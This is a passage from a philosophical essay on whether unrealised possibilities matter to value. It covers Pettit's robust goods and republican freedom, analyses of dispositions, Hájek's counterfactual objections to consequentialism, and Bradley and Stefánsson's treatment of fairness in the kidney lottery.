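Southwood took the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who develops it most fully in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). Pettit is a consequentialist, so he judges actions by how good their outcomes are from an impartial point of view. According to Hurley's review of the book, Bernard Williams and others had complained that such theories undermine friendship and virtue. Pettit wants to show that a consequentialist can count both as goods.

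He separates thin benefits from robust goods. The thin benefits are the care you get from a lover, the truth you get from an honest person, and the room to act as you choose that you get from someone who respects you. These people give you the robust goods of love, honesty and respect only if they would also provide the benefits in other circumstances, as long as their reasons for providing them still held, nothing more important overrode those reasons, and they were still able to act on them.

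The likelihood of those other circumstances makes no difference. It matters that your lover would go on caring for you if you turned out, like Jack in Oscar Wilde's comedy, to have a name she disliked, even if there is almost no chance of that. Pettit (2018), in *Restating the claims*, explains why. People want a vaccine only because it makes an illness less likely. But when the danger comes from another person's free choices, they want security as well as good odds, which is why they are glad of the law's protection even among people who mean them well. A loving disposition gives some security against the lover's whims and weaknesses, because she doesn't ask herself whether caring for you is still worthwhile for her.

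Pettit adds that love constitutes this security rather than causing it, just as having the right antibodies constitutes immunity. Once the antibodies are in your blood, you are immune without anything further having to happen. The comparison should interest anyone who denies modal facts, since antibodies are part of the actual world.

### The kind master and the idle king

Pettit had already made a similar argument about freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). On one common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Republicans, in a tradition that goes back to Rome, think people are unfree if they have a master, however he treats them. Pettit's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Republicanism* (2003), gives an eighteenth-century version of this view, that "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". Southwood describes a slave whose master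 never whips him, helps to educate his children and sends him vintage champagne on his birthday. The master could still do all kinds of unpleasant things to him if he wanted to.

The encyclopedia's current entry on *Republicanism* gives two examples that can make the other view look strange. A slave who learns to read his master's moods and keep him happy will suffer less interference, so on that view he becomes freer. A colony neglected by its empire would lose freedom by winning independence if its new government passed more laws than the old one did.

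Southwood applies the argument to democracy. Pugnatia conquers its peaceful neighbour Pacifistia for its uranium, but lets the Pacifistians go on electing governments and making their own laws. They still govern themselves, so it is puzzling that the conquest should offend against democracy. Southwood also supposes that a much nastier neighbour, Fascistia, would very probably have invaded if Pugnatia hadn't. The occupation therefore makes the Pacifistians more likely to go on governing themselves, so a risk to their self-government can't explain the offence.

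He concludes that democracy requires more than self-government. The people's will must determine what the country does, and it must also be true that their will would still do so if whoever holds the highest authority changed their mind. In another of his examples, an absolute monarch spends his days in his harem and leaves the country to his brothers, who admire John Stuart Mill and hold elections. People fill the coffee houses and politics flourishes, but the king could have them shot with one call to the army. Although his subjects govern themselves, they don't rule themselves, and to do so they would need at least a constitution that restrained him.

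Critics of the republican view, beginning perhaps with William Paley in 1785, have said that it only redescribes *secure* non-interference. Pettit replies that an exceptionally kind master also makes interference unlikely, yet his slave still has a master. The reply relies on an intuition about slavery, but a strong one, and critics who care only about how likely interference is have to explain it away.

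Andric (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, rejects Pettit's whole theory of value, arguing that it implies very implausible value judgements. Isaac Taylor disputes one judgement, that a harm is worse if the person who does it would have done it in more circumstances. On Pettit's view, it is therefore worse to break a promise because keeping it is a little inconvenient than to break it only because keeping it is a serious burden. Taylor argues that people who would do harm in more circumstances have a more constrained will, so their victims are less subject to it. Pettit allows that this might be true of a sworn enemy who wants to do harm for its own sake. But he denies it of ordinary selfish people, because the more reasons they would accept for harming you, the more exposed you are. I think most readers would find Pettit's argument stronger, but his principle makes an actual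 harm worse because of harms that never happened.

### What an untested disposition is

Southwood takes no stand on whether modally demanding properties reduce to occurrent ones. Someone who denies modal facts can't stay neutral, and has to explain what an untested friend's loyalty consists in.

Empiricists in the early twentieth century hoped to define dispositions without using "would". The logician's "if" lets in too much here, as it did with "observable", since a stone that nobody ever puts in water would count as soluble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Rudolf Carnap's way round this, which he called a reduction sentence. Write W for "someone puts x into water", S for "x is soluble" and D for "x dissolves". Then, for every x,

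W → (S ↔ D).

The reduction sentence for "soluble" classifies only things that people have put in water, and the soluble ones are those that dissolved. Carnap accepted this limit. A reduction sentence for "loyal" would likewise apply only to friends whom trouble had tested. This is the strictest form of the actual-trials reading, and it leaves out untested friends, who are the ones who make loyalty a puzzle.

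Later philosophers mostly turned to counterfactuals. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. It allows a friend to be loyal even if that loyalty is never tested, but it has well-known counterexamples.

A *fink* changes a disposition when it is tested. C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire dead. While nothing touches the wire, it is live, and so disposed to conduct electricity. But it wouldn't conduct if a conductor touched it.

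A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect without changing the disposition. A glass in thick packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile.

With a *mimic*, the effect would occur without the disposition. Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

The same things can happen to friends as to a machine disposed to stop on command. Your friend is no less loyal when snow has closed the roads and she wouldn't reach you if you were in trouble. She is also loyal now even if news of your trouble would give her a stroke that destroyed her affection for you. A false friend isn't loyal, even if the conditional "he would stand by you if you were in trouble" is true because your rich aunt would pay him to do so. Pettit allows for the snow and the stroke by requiring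 a friend to help only while she is still able to act on her reasons.

These cases give some support to the occurrent-property reading. If people valued only the truth of the conditional, snow would make your friend less valuable and your aunt's money would make the false friend more valuable. People seem to value something in the friend herself, which can be present when the conditional is false and missing when it is true. A realist can agree, but say that this something is a modal property, namely the disposition.

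Lewis repaired the analysis in 1997. In his version, slightly simplified, x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C held and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to do M. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Martin's wire meets this condition because it has free electrons, and if it kept them when a conductor touched it, it would conduct. But as Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the repair doesn't solve the problem of masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still wouldn't break.

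Lewis could answer that the packed glass is disposed to break only when someone strikes it *without the packing*. This fits poorly with his view that exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions, because an unpacked duplicate of the glass is disposed to break when someone strikes it. In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek adds that a thing can have a disposition and yet *might* not display it when tested. Most people, for example, would still call a friend loyal after one lapse. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

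Van Fraassen can accept an imperfect definition as long as it gives people an actual property to value, and Lewis's B is such a property. The words "would together cause" can then describe what follows from B in an accepted theory. Armstrong similarly held that calling a glass fragile is shorthand for saying that, given the laws of nature, we can infer its breaking from its being struck. He disliked the alternative because the nature of an unbroken glass would then include a reference to a breaking that never occurs. Van Fraassen has to replace Armstrong's laws with an accepted theory.

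Some realists reply that there may be no occurrent properties for dispositions to rest on. Physicists describe an electron's charge by what charged things do to one another, and electrons seem to have no parts whose arrangement could explain it. Neil Williams answers that physicists describe particles this way because they can only learn about them by bombarding them and watching what happens, so the descriptions don't show that particles have no other properties. A constructive empiricist can leave the question open for electrons, since she already suspends belief about them, but she still needs to say something about the dispositions of friends.

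### The friend's character and the master's law

On the occurrent-property reading, you value a loyal friend for her present character. Nobody has a table of measurements for loyalty like the physiologist's for gun flashes, but Pettit's account of love and honesty helps. He says that a person who acts from either one deliberates within a perspective that excludes some options from consideration. When a real friend hears your bad news, she doesn't start working out what she would lose by staying in touch. This is an actual feature of how she thinks, on ordinary days as well as in a crisis.

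The occurrent-property reading fits freedom even better. Pettit wrote in 1997 that you have freedom from domination "from the moment that the institutions are in place". He illustrates this with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. In his version, Torvald has no wish to dominate his wife Nora, but the law gives him power over her anyway, so she can read the books she likes only with his permission. On the occurrent-property reading, the problem with her position is the marriage law, which is in force whatever Torvald wants.

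Lewis required the property B to be intrinsic, and the marriage law isn't an intrinsic property of either Nora or Torvald. But some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. Sydney Shoemaker observed that the key to his front door could lose its disposition to open the door just because someone changed the lock, and Jennifer McKitrick adds vulnerability and visibility as further examples. A person's freedom can also depend on her surroundings.

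But a law protects people only if it is enforced, and "the police would come" is a counterfactual. If courts have punished other men who abused their power, and the same courts are still sitting, then the law that restrains this man has a record of enforcement, even if he never tests it. Your friend's loyalty to you may have no such record. The general record of human character isn't reassuring either. Philosophers influenced by situationism, which holds that people's circumstances have a massive effect on their behaviour, conclude that we lack traits such as honesty. Southwood notes that their argument only works if honesty is modally demanding, meaning that an honest person would also tell the truth in other circumstances. Someone who valued only actual truthful behaviour could ignore the argument.

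### Warmth, duty and stubbornness

One loyal friend stands by you out of warmth, another out of a strict sense of duty, and a third out of stubbornness. Their mental states are so different that if loyalty is an occurrent property, it is hard to say which property it is.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson raised this problem in 1982 against the view that a disposition is the same property as its physical basis. Some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Fragility can't be identical with both. In Prior and Jackson's view, it is a second-order property, the property of having some property that plays the right causal role. That gives fragile things something in common, but specifying the role brings back claims about what the thing would do. Stephen Mumford suggests instead that each *instance* of fragility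 is identical with an instance of its basis, so that the fragility of this glass just is its weak bonding. This would tell you what you value in each of your three friends, but not why they belong together. A realist can give a very simple explanation, that all three would stand by you.

There may be less variety than there seems. Pettit denies that a spontaneous inclination or a felt pressure to help could substitute for love, since the care would end when the inclination or pressure did. The stubborn man may fail for the same reason. But warmth and duty are still different states, and institutions vary too. A constitutional monarchy and a republic can both meet Southwood's requirement, and a master has less power over people if the law restrains him or if they stop depending on him.

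The best reply is that the two states support the same inference. In the psychology that most of us accept, "she is fond of him and he is in trouble" implies that she will help, other things being equal, and so does "she feels bound to him and he is in trouble". People group the states together for that reason, much as they call both arsenic and cyanide poisons although the chemistry differs. They have also seen both motives lead people to help in real emergencies, so the grouping doesn't rest on theory alone.

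Loyalty also comes in degrees, which a single conditional can't capture. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that one thing is more disposed than another to act a certain way in certain conditions if it would act that way in a greater proportion of the possible cases where those conditions hold. Context helps fix what proportion is enough to count as having the disposition. Van Fraassen could count cases within an accepted model. But there are infinitely many ways for a friend to be in trouble, and nobody has a principled way to compare the proportions, whether or not the cases are real possibilities.

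So the reply explains why people treat warmth and duty as the same virtue, and anyone choosing friends can use it. The drawback is that loyalty is no longer a single occurrent property. Each friend's state is actual, but it counts as loyalty only because of what an accepted theory implies about it. Suppose psychologists found that a sense of duty collapses under serious fear. A realist would say that dutiful friends had never been as loyal as people thought, including those who lived and died in comfort. Van Fraassen can say this too, from within the new theory. But he also has to say that there was no modal fact about those comfortable friends for the old theory to get wrong.

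### A state that never does anything

One can also fairly ask why the friend's state matters, apart from what it would lead to. If a pattern in her brain never affects anything, it seems no more important than her blood type.

Pettit answers that we value love or honesty in itself, because it secures the benefit by its nature. Van Fraassen can't accept this as it stands. On his view, a claim that a state secures care in circumstances that never arise is a claim about what follows in a model, and that isn't what people cherish in their friends.

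He does better to point out that these states usually have actual effects. Sven Nyholm complained that Pettit's account of love as a robust disposition to provide care leaves out most of what people want from love, and Pettit largely agreed. A loyal friend also enjoys your company, listens to you, and doesn't keep accounts. Domination, too, has everyday effects, even when nobody interferes. In his 2003 encyclopedia entry, Pettit describes people who have to watch for the whims of the powerful and may need to adopt a servile attitude, while free people can look anyone in the eye.

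This answer helps less with Southwood's examples. In one, you know that your child will never be in a position to gain by lying, but that she would lie with impunity if she were. He thinks you would still have a reason to want her to be different, because you may care about her character. Similarly, a slave may know that his master will never interfere with him and still wish to be free.

Van Fraassen can reasonably reply that the law counts the slave as another man's property, and that the slave can object to this whatever his master does. Southwood himself says that what we have reason to care about in freedom is having a certain kind of status, and legal status is a fact about the actual world. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Abolition changes a slave's status on the day it takes effect, even if his former master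 would never have interfered with him.

The case of the child is harder. Her dishonesty will probably show in what she thinks and feels, perhaps in her amusement at other people's successful frauds, and a parent can reasonably dislike that. But suppose it doesn't show. Then the only thing wrong with her is some dormant feature of her brain that, according to the best psychology, would lead her to lie in situations she will never face. The parent can explain why that feature matters only by mentioning lies that nobody will ever tell. A realist about modal facts thinks those lies are a perfectly good reason to care. Someone who denies modal facts should probably say that the parent's regret is a sensible habit, learned among people who do face temptation, and that its justification doesn't apply in this case.

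Southwood leaves room for a view like this, since he allows that honesty and friendship might matter only because people need them for something less demanding, such as certain valuable experiences. The realist's advantage is also smaller than it seems. Lewis thought that exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions, so on his view too the child can't become honest unless something actual about her changes. He and van Fraassen would tell the parent to hope for the same change in the child's brain, and would disagree only about why it was worth hoping for.

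## The better act that was not done

People often say that you acted wrongly because you could have done something else that would have turned out better. Like a parent's worry about a child who would lie but never will, this judgement is about something that never happened, but it is much more common.

Objective consequentialism bases all of morality on this judgement. It says the right act is the one with the best consequences, for everyone and in the long run, whatever the agent knew or intended. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that this definition either makes no sense or presupposes facts that probably don't exist. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, had already argued briefly that the theory can't work if there is no truth about how a chance event would have turned out. Unlike van Fraassen, Hájek believes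 in objective chances, which are modal. So if he is right, the judgement is problematic even for people who accept modal facts.

### The old lady and the pub

Suppose you could either help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. To judge whether you did the right thing, an objective consequentialist must compare the consequences of helping her with those that going to the pub *would* have had. Comparing only actual consequences wouldn't work, because you never went to the pub, so going there had none. The consequences of helping her would be the only ones to compare, and so trivially both the best and the worst.

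Hájek first supposes that some events are matters of chance. If you had gone to the pub, someone there might have tossed a coin that in fact nobody tossed. Hájek thinks it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would not have, because it might have landed either way. Stalnaker thinks it is indeterminate which of these counterfactuals is true, but on either view neither is simply true.

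One coin may not matter much, but small acts also affect who is born. If you delay a couple by a few seconds, a different sperm may reach the egg, producing a different child with different descendants. The value of everything that would have followed your trip to the pub therefore depends on the outcomes of countless chance events that never happened. A consequentialist who accepts that it is almost always indeterminate which of two acts is better would have to say this even about donating to Oxfam and going on a killing spree. Hájek reasonably thinks that any theory with that result is absurd.

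He also describes a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, because they might not. So if we judge him only by what would happen, we fail to condemn him properly. A consequentialist can reply that the psychopath would certainly expose billions of people to a terrible risk. But this reply counts only the badness of being at risk, not the much greater badness of dying.

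Determinism doesn't help, because the laws fix everything that follows only given an exact state of the world at one moment, and "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify one. You could have walked in 17 milliseconds after a given second, or 18. If tiny differences like this affect who is born, one arrival might lead to a generation of saints and the other to a generation of tyrants. There is no truth about which arrival you would have made, so there is none about whether going to the pub would have been better. Helping the old lady would still count as better if every way of going to the pub led to a worse history, but the consequentialist has no reason to expect that.

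She can try describing the options more finely, but then she faces Hájek's main dilemma. "Going to the pub" is something you can decide to do, but it leaves the later history open. "Going to the pub at exactly 17 milliseconds past, and then moving your hands in exactly this way" leaves less open, but nobody can choose to do that rather than arrive a millisecond later, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. Even if God told you which millisecond would lead to the saints, you couldn't aim for it. A description in between doesn't work either, because you can perhaps choose the second in which you arrive, but a great many different histories are still compatible with arriving in that second.

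Even an exact description of your arrival would not settle what would have happened, because under the laws that also depends on the state of everything else. Hájek argues that we cannot solve this by holding everything else fixed as it actually was, because any act disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, and because in a deterministic world you could have gone to the pub only if the laws or the whole past had been different, which could have happened in many ways. His argument is stronger for the long run than for the short run. Few people would accept that the disturbance from your arrival leaves it open whether the pub would still have had a roof that evening.

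Philosophers had already objected that consequentialism leaves us clueless, because nobody can foresee the effects of an act over centuries. That objection assumes there is a fact about what a different act would have led to, even if we can't know it. Hájek argues that there is no such fact. He compares the question to whether Sherlock Holmes had an odd number of hairs, which even God could not answer, because Conan Doyle never settled it.

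Non-consequentialists face this problem too. Most people who believe in a duty to keep promises think you may break one if keeping it would have dreadful consequences, and a kind surgeon has to care whether an operation would help. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a related puzzle for the account of harm on which an event harms you if you would have been better off without it.

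### The wheel of fortune

*Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (Hare 2011) describes a much simpler choice. You can take $20, or you can spin a wheel with alternating red and black sectors and win $100 if it stops on red and nothing if it stops on black. Where the wheel stops depends on exactly how hard you push it. If you take the $20, you never push the wheel, so there is no fact about how hard you would have pushed it or what you would have won.

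Now suppose you will in fact spin and get black. Someone who knew this and wished you well would want you to decline, since $20 is better than nothing. Hare thinks you still have most reason to spin, even if you know that "if you spin, you will get a black" is true. It is true only because you are going to spin. If you declined because of it, it would no longer be true, and Hare holds that nothing can be a reason for an act if the act would make it false. He concludes that "ought" has two objective senses, which can conflict. One concerns what a rational and omniscient well-wisher would want you to do, and the other concerns what you have most reason to do.

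Hare's principle about reasons looks too strong. Hunger is a good reason to eat a sandwich, even though eating it gets rid of the hunger. It is also hard to believe that someone who knew she would get black should spin anyway. But his description of the wheel has a consequence for regret that doesn't depend on the principle. A woman who spins and gets black can regret not taking the $20, because the offer guaranteed it. If she declines to spin, she can't regret missing out on $100, because it isn't true that she would have won it. She also can't congratulate herself on avoiding black, and can regret only that she turned down a good gamble.

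### A full answer to every "what if"

Some philosophers, whom Hájek calls counterfactists, think there is always a complete answer to what would have happened. They hold that for any supposition A, there is one entire possible world that would have been actual if A had been true, and that a counterfact makes this so. A counterfact is a basic modal fact that isn't determined by what actually happened. The idea goes back to followers of the Jesuit Luis de Molina, who were mainly interested in what people would freely choose. Hájek lists John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss, Moritz Schulz and H. Orri Stefánsson among its modern defenders, and to some extent Richard Bradley. Stalnaker's theory inspired some of them, but Stalnaker himself isn't committed to counterfacts.

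According to a counterfactist, "you would have arrived at 17 milliseconds past" may well be true, and it sounds ridiculous only because nobody could know it. One of the main arguments for this view compares counterfactuals with predictions. If I say a coin will land heads and it does, many philosophers think my statement was true when I made it, even though the outcome was a matter of chance. "Would" is the past tense of "will", so it is natural to treat a counterfactual as a prediction from a starting point that never happened, and to suppose that it can be true in the same way.

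Hájek answers that most predictions have a "moment of reckoning". We toss the coin, and an ordinary event makes the prediction true or false. If nobody tosses the coin, no such event occurs, and he doesn't know how to begin describing the fact that is supposed to take its place. Counterfactists also need a whole history for every supposition, and since the counterfacts could presumably have been different, they need further counterfacts about how those would have differed, and so on without end. Nobody thinks that whether a coin *will* land heads depends on the context of the conversation, but most philosophers think the truth of a counterfactual does, so there may have to be a separate history for every context.

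Khoo (2021), in *No fact of the middle*, raises an objection that bears more directly on values. If there were facts about what would have happened, we wouldn't know them, so we often wouldn't know whether regret was fitting. But in some cases we clearly do know. Suppose a man refuses a free ticket for a coin toss that would have paid him $1,000 on heads, and the toss is then cancelled. He plainly has something to regret, even without knowing how the coin would have landed. Khoo admits that his own position awkwardly commits him to saying that "it would have landed heads" isn't true of a fair coin that nobody flipped, yet might be true for all anyone knows. He argues that this tension can be resolved.

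The number of counterfacts probably won't worry someone who already believes in them. But an empiricist would worry that counterfacts, like primitive laws, could differ between two worlds that match in every event. If only a counterfact settles whether your trip to the pub would have been a catastrophe, no experience could bear on whether you were right to help the old lady.

### Nearer consequences, chances and opinions

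One of the three ways Hájek considers to rescue consequentialism is to count only consequences that are fairly near and not too specific. For example, if you had gone to the pub, you would have had fun for an hour or two. Most people accept counterfactuals like this, and they don't depend on timing down to the millisecond. Hájek thinks even these are false, because you might have got into a fight, but he admits this is an unusual opinion.

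Van Fraassen can count more claims about what would have happened as true than Hájek can, because of what he lets speakers hold fixed. Someone who holds fixed that your friends were at the pub and in a good mood, and that you always enjoy yourself when they are, can truly say that you would have had fun. But this doesn't help with the doomsday device. The possible disaster is immediate and easy to describe, yet it still isn't true that it would happen. We need probabilities to explain what is wrong with connecting the device.

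Hájek therefore prefers to define the value of an act as an average. Take every outcome O that might follow an act A, and multiply its value by its chance given A. Then add up the results:

EV(A) = Σ ch(O | A) × V(O).

Here ch is objective chance and V is value. The total for an act is its expected value, and the right act is the one with the highest. With the doomsday device, the death of billions gets a weight of one half, so connecting it counts as monstrous. Hájek thinks the chance of an outcome given that you go to the pub is a feature of the actual world, even if you stay away.

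Chances also help with clumsiness. Arriving a millisecond later may change which children are born, but it hardly changes the chance that one of them will be a tyrant. Hájek illustrates this with a Galton board, an upright board with pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but many balls dropped from the same point form a bell-shaped heap, and moving that point to the left moves the heap to the left. He thinks that killing people rather than giving to Oxfam similarly shifts the distribution of possible futures towards the worse ones. This is plausible for such an extreme choice. It is less clear that either act has better long-run chances in the case of the old lady and the pub, and Hájek admits that many cases are hard.

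Van Fraassen can't use this rescue as it stands, because an objective chance is itself a modal fact. Saying that an untossed coin has a one-half chance of landing heads if tossed is a claim about what might happen. Philosophers have tried to define chances without modality, most simply as actual frequencies. But if a coin is tossed once and then melted down, its frequency of heads is one or zero, and nobody wants to conclude that its chance of heads was too. *Hypothetical* frequencies are modal again, since they depend on what would happen in a long run of tosses. Lewis's account, on which the chances are the ones in the best summary of what actually happens, avoids that problem, but someone who rejects his account of laws has similar reasons to reject it.

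The remaining rescue replaces chances with credences, which are a person's own degrees of belief. Van Fraassen has no difficulty with these, since they are facts about an actual person. But they make a poor basis for morality if the only rule is that they must obey the laws of probability. Someone could be perfectly consistent and still be confident that killing people improves the world. Hájek wants further constraints, and one of them is Lewis's Principal Principle. In a simplified form, where C stands for a rational person's credences, it is

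C(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

If you are sure that the chance of rain is 70 per cent, you should be 70 per cent confident that it will rain. This constrains credences, but it reintroduces objective chance.

### An expert in place of a chance

Van Fraassen's substitute, which he gives in *Laws and Symmetry*, is to treat a theory as an expert. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster. When she gives rain a probability of 70 per cent, you adopt 70 per cent as your own opinion. You don't need to believe that the sky contains a quantity called the chance of rain, which she has managed to detect. In the same way, someone who accepts a theory that yields probabilities lets those probabilities guide her opinion on the theory's subject. If q(A) is the probability that the expert gives to A, then

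C(A | q(A) = x) = x.

This has the same form as the Principal Principle, but q is the forecaster's or the theory's probability, not a property of the rain. Deferring no longer makes sense once you know more than the expert, for instance because you have looked out of the window.

Anyone who accepts medicine, physics and some common sense about people can then calculate expected values by using q instead of ch. She needs the probability of each outcome given both the act and the circumstances. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but only because they look at the sky first. For someone who has already seen the sky, taking an umbrella doesn't make rain more likely.

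A realist will ask van Fraassen why we should trust one expert and not another. Her own answer is that good experts are the ones whose probabilities match the chances. Van Fraassen has to point to their records. A forecaster deserves some trust if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she announces 70 per cent, and if her other probabilities match the frequencies equally well. But the realist also has to judge forecasters by their records, because nobody can observe a chance directly.

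The substitute has a drawback. For centuries doctors bled their patients, following the accepted medicine of the time. On Hájek's view, they could have been choosing objectively worse treatments, because the chances of recovery were lower than they thought. Van Fraassen can say that bleeding was a bad treatment according to the medicine that *we* accept, and that actual patients did badly. But he can't say that the doctors were also wrong about a chance. I doubt that many patients would care about the difference, because they wanted to get better.

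### Before the choice and after it

Someone deciding whether to spin Hare's wheel can do without counterfacts. Suppose that she accepts a theory on which red and black are equally probable however hard people push, within reason. Then spinning is worth

½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50,

and declining is worth $20. If she cares only about the expected amount of money, she should spin.

While she is deciding, "if I spin, I may well win" isn't yet contrary to fact. If she spins, its antecedent comes true and the result can be observed. One spin can't show that a probability of one half was wrong, but if 800 of a thousand spins came up red, she would have very good reason to think so and should consult a different expert. She will never see the result of the option she turns down, but other people have spun similar wheels, and their results bear on her choice too. The actual-trials reading is most useful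 here, because the trials guide a choice that somebody still has to make.

Now suppose she declines, takes her $20 and later wonders whether she made a mistake. Van Fraassen can tell her that the gamble was worth $50 according to the theory she accepted, so she gave up $30 in expected value. That is a reasonable criticism of her choice, and she can learn from it.

A counterfactist thinks there is something else to know. If the wheel would have stopped on red, declining cost her $80, and if it would have stopped on black, declining saved her $20. If she thinks the two equally likely, her expected loss is

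½ × $80 − ½ × $20 = $30.

Van Fraassen gets the same figure without counterfacts. As long as her credences in the counterfacts match the theory's probabilities, believing in them makes no difference to what she should do. It matters only afterwards, when she asks whether she *really* lost $80 or saved $20. She can't check, and her answer wouldn't improve her next choice. Some people do let the prospect of regret affect their choices, which is one explanation of the pattern the economist Maurice Allais found in choices between gambles.

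Some questions asked in hindsight are easier to answer. If she spins and gets black, she can truly say that she would have had $20 if she had declined, because this follows from the terms of the offer. In another kind of case, named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, you turn down a bet on heads, somebody else tosses the coin anyway, and it lands heads. Most people will say that you would have won, because they don't think your bet would have affected the toss, and so they hold its result fixed. They can't do this with the wheel if she declines, because then there is no actual spin.

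Van Fraassen can explain why people say that you would have won, but his account equally allows someone to leave the result of the toss open and say only that you would have had an even chance. It is then unclear whether turning down the bet was a mistake. This is a version of Hájek's worry about context. If rightness depends on counterfactuals, and counterfactuals depend on what a speaker finds salient or holds fixed, then whether you acted rightly seems to depend on these things too. Hájek doubts that moral judgements depend on context at all, and doubts even more that they do so in the same ways as counterfactuals.

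The best reply is that people ask about past choices for different purposes, and each purpose settles what to hold fixed. Someone deciding whether to blame you should use what you could have known when you chose, which excludes the result of the toss, while someone working out how much money you missed should include it. Once the purpose is settled, neither can change the answer by finding something else salient. But this reply gives up the idea that an act is simply right or wrong according to how its alternatives would have turned out. A psychopath who connects the doomsday device and gets tails has harmed nobody, and on this view we can still condemn him without any claim about how the coin would have landed on another toss.

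## The kidney lottery: when what could have been changes the value of what is

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. The hospital gives it to Ann, and Bob dies. Most people think this is less bad if the hospital tossed a fair coin than if it simply picked Ann, even though Ann lives and Bob dies in both cases. The coin toss seems to matter because Bob would have lived if the coin had landed the other way.

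With the old lady and the pub, the question was whether an unrealised alternative could make an act wrong. In the kidney case, something that never happened seems to change how good an outcome is. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) accepts that it does and builds a theory of rational preference around this. The kidney case is a version of one that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967, and it is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice.

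### An average cannot exceed both its terms

According to expected utility theory, a rational person ranks options by their expected value, using her own number, or utility, for the value of each outcome. Write u(Ann) for the utility of Ann's getting the kidney and u(Bob) for the utility of Bob's getting it. Someone who prefers a fair lottery to picking either patient then needs both of these to hold:

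u(Ann) < ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob)

u(Bob) < ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob)

The upper line is true only if u(Bob) is greater than u(Ann), and the lower line only if u(Ann) is greater than u(Bob). No utilities satisfy both, because an average can't exceed both of the two numbers being averaged.

The preference conflicts with separability, the principle that people should ignore any circumstances in which two options have the same result and compare the options in the remaining ones. Suppose Ann gets the kidney if the coin lands heads, and Bob gets it if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the lottery has the same result as picking Ann. So someone who prefers the lottery to picking Ann must prefer that Bob get the kidney if the coin lands tails. By the same reasoning, if she prefers the lottery to picking Bob, she must prefer that Ann get the kidney if the coin lands heads. A person who favours neither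 patient, and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, can't have both preferences.

Allais's choices between gambles violate separability too. In a version from Bradley and Stefánsson's later *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, somebody draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prize depends on which lottery you chose.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
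| L1 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so they cancel out of each comparison. With prizes in millions, preferring L2 to L1 requires

11u(1) > u(0) + 10u(5),

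and preferring L3 to L4 requires

u(0) + 10u(5) > 11u(1).

These contradict each other. Leonard Savage, who developed one of the main versions of expected utility theory, thought that people who choose this way are making an error. But regret is a sensible explanation for their choices. If you choose L1 and draw ticket 1, you get nothing when you could have had a million for certain. With L3, ninety tickets pay nothing, but 89 of those would have paid nothing under L4 as well, so if you lose, you probably have no reason to regret your choice.

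Lara Buchak explains the same choices as aversion to risk. Bradley and Stefánsson object that her theory can't handle the kidney case, because on her theory too a lottery is never worth more than its best prize. They prefer a single solution for both cases, in which regret and fairness are two ways of caring about what could have been. That is an advantage only if the two preferences have a common source. In the later paper, they leave open whether regret or risk explains Allais's choices.

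### From Jeffrey's formula to pairs of worlds

John Broome's solution is to describe the outcomes more fully. Ann's getting the kidney in a fair lottery is then a different outcome from her getting it because a doctor picked her, and it can have a different value. Bradley and Stefánsson find this incomplete because it doesn't explain what makes the lottery outcome fair. Redescribing outcomes also needs some limit, as Broome agrees, or decision theorists could make any choice look rational.

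Their own solution starts from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which measures the desirability of propositions. A proposition is treated as the set of possible worlds where it is true, and its desirability is

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × Prob(w | A).

Here w ranges over the worlds, and Prob(w | A) is the probability that w is the actual world if A is true. An act is a proposition that you can make true. Suppose a picnic is worth 8 to you if it's sunny and 0 if it rains, and the chance of sunshine is three in four and of rain one in four. The picnic's desirability is then 6.

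For the lottery, which we can call L, this gives

Des(L) = Des(Ann and L) × Prob(Ann | L) + Des(Bob and L) × Prob(Bob | L).

Jeffrey's theory allows the kidney preference, since it doesn't require Des(Ann and L) to equal Des(Ann), but it doesn't explain how the lottery makes the difference. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by adding counterfactuals to the propositions that have desirabilities. They need counterfactuals rather than plain "if" sentences. Once everybody knows that the coin landed heads, "if it landed tails, Bob got the kidney" is no use, while "if it had landed tails, Bob would have got the kidney" is what seems to matter.

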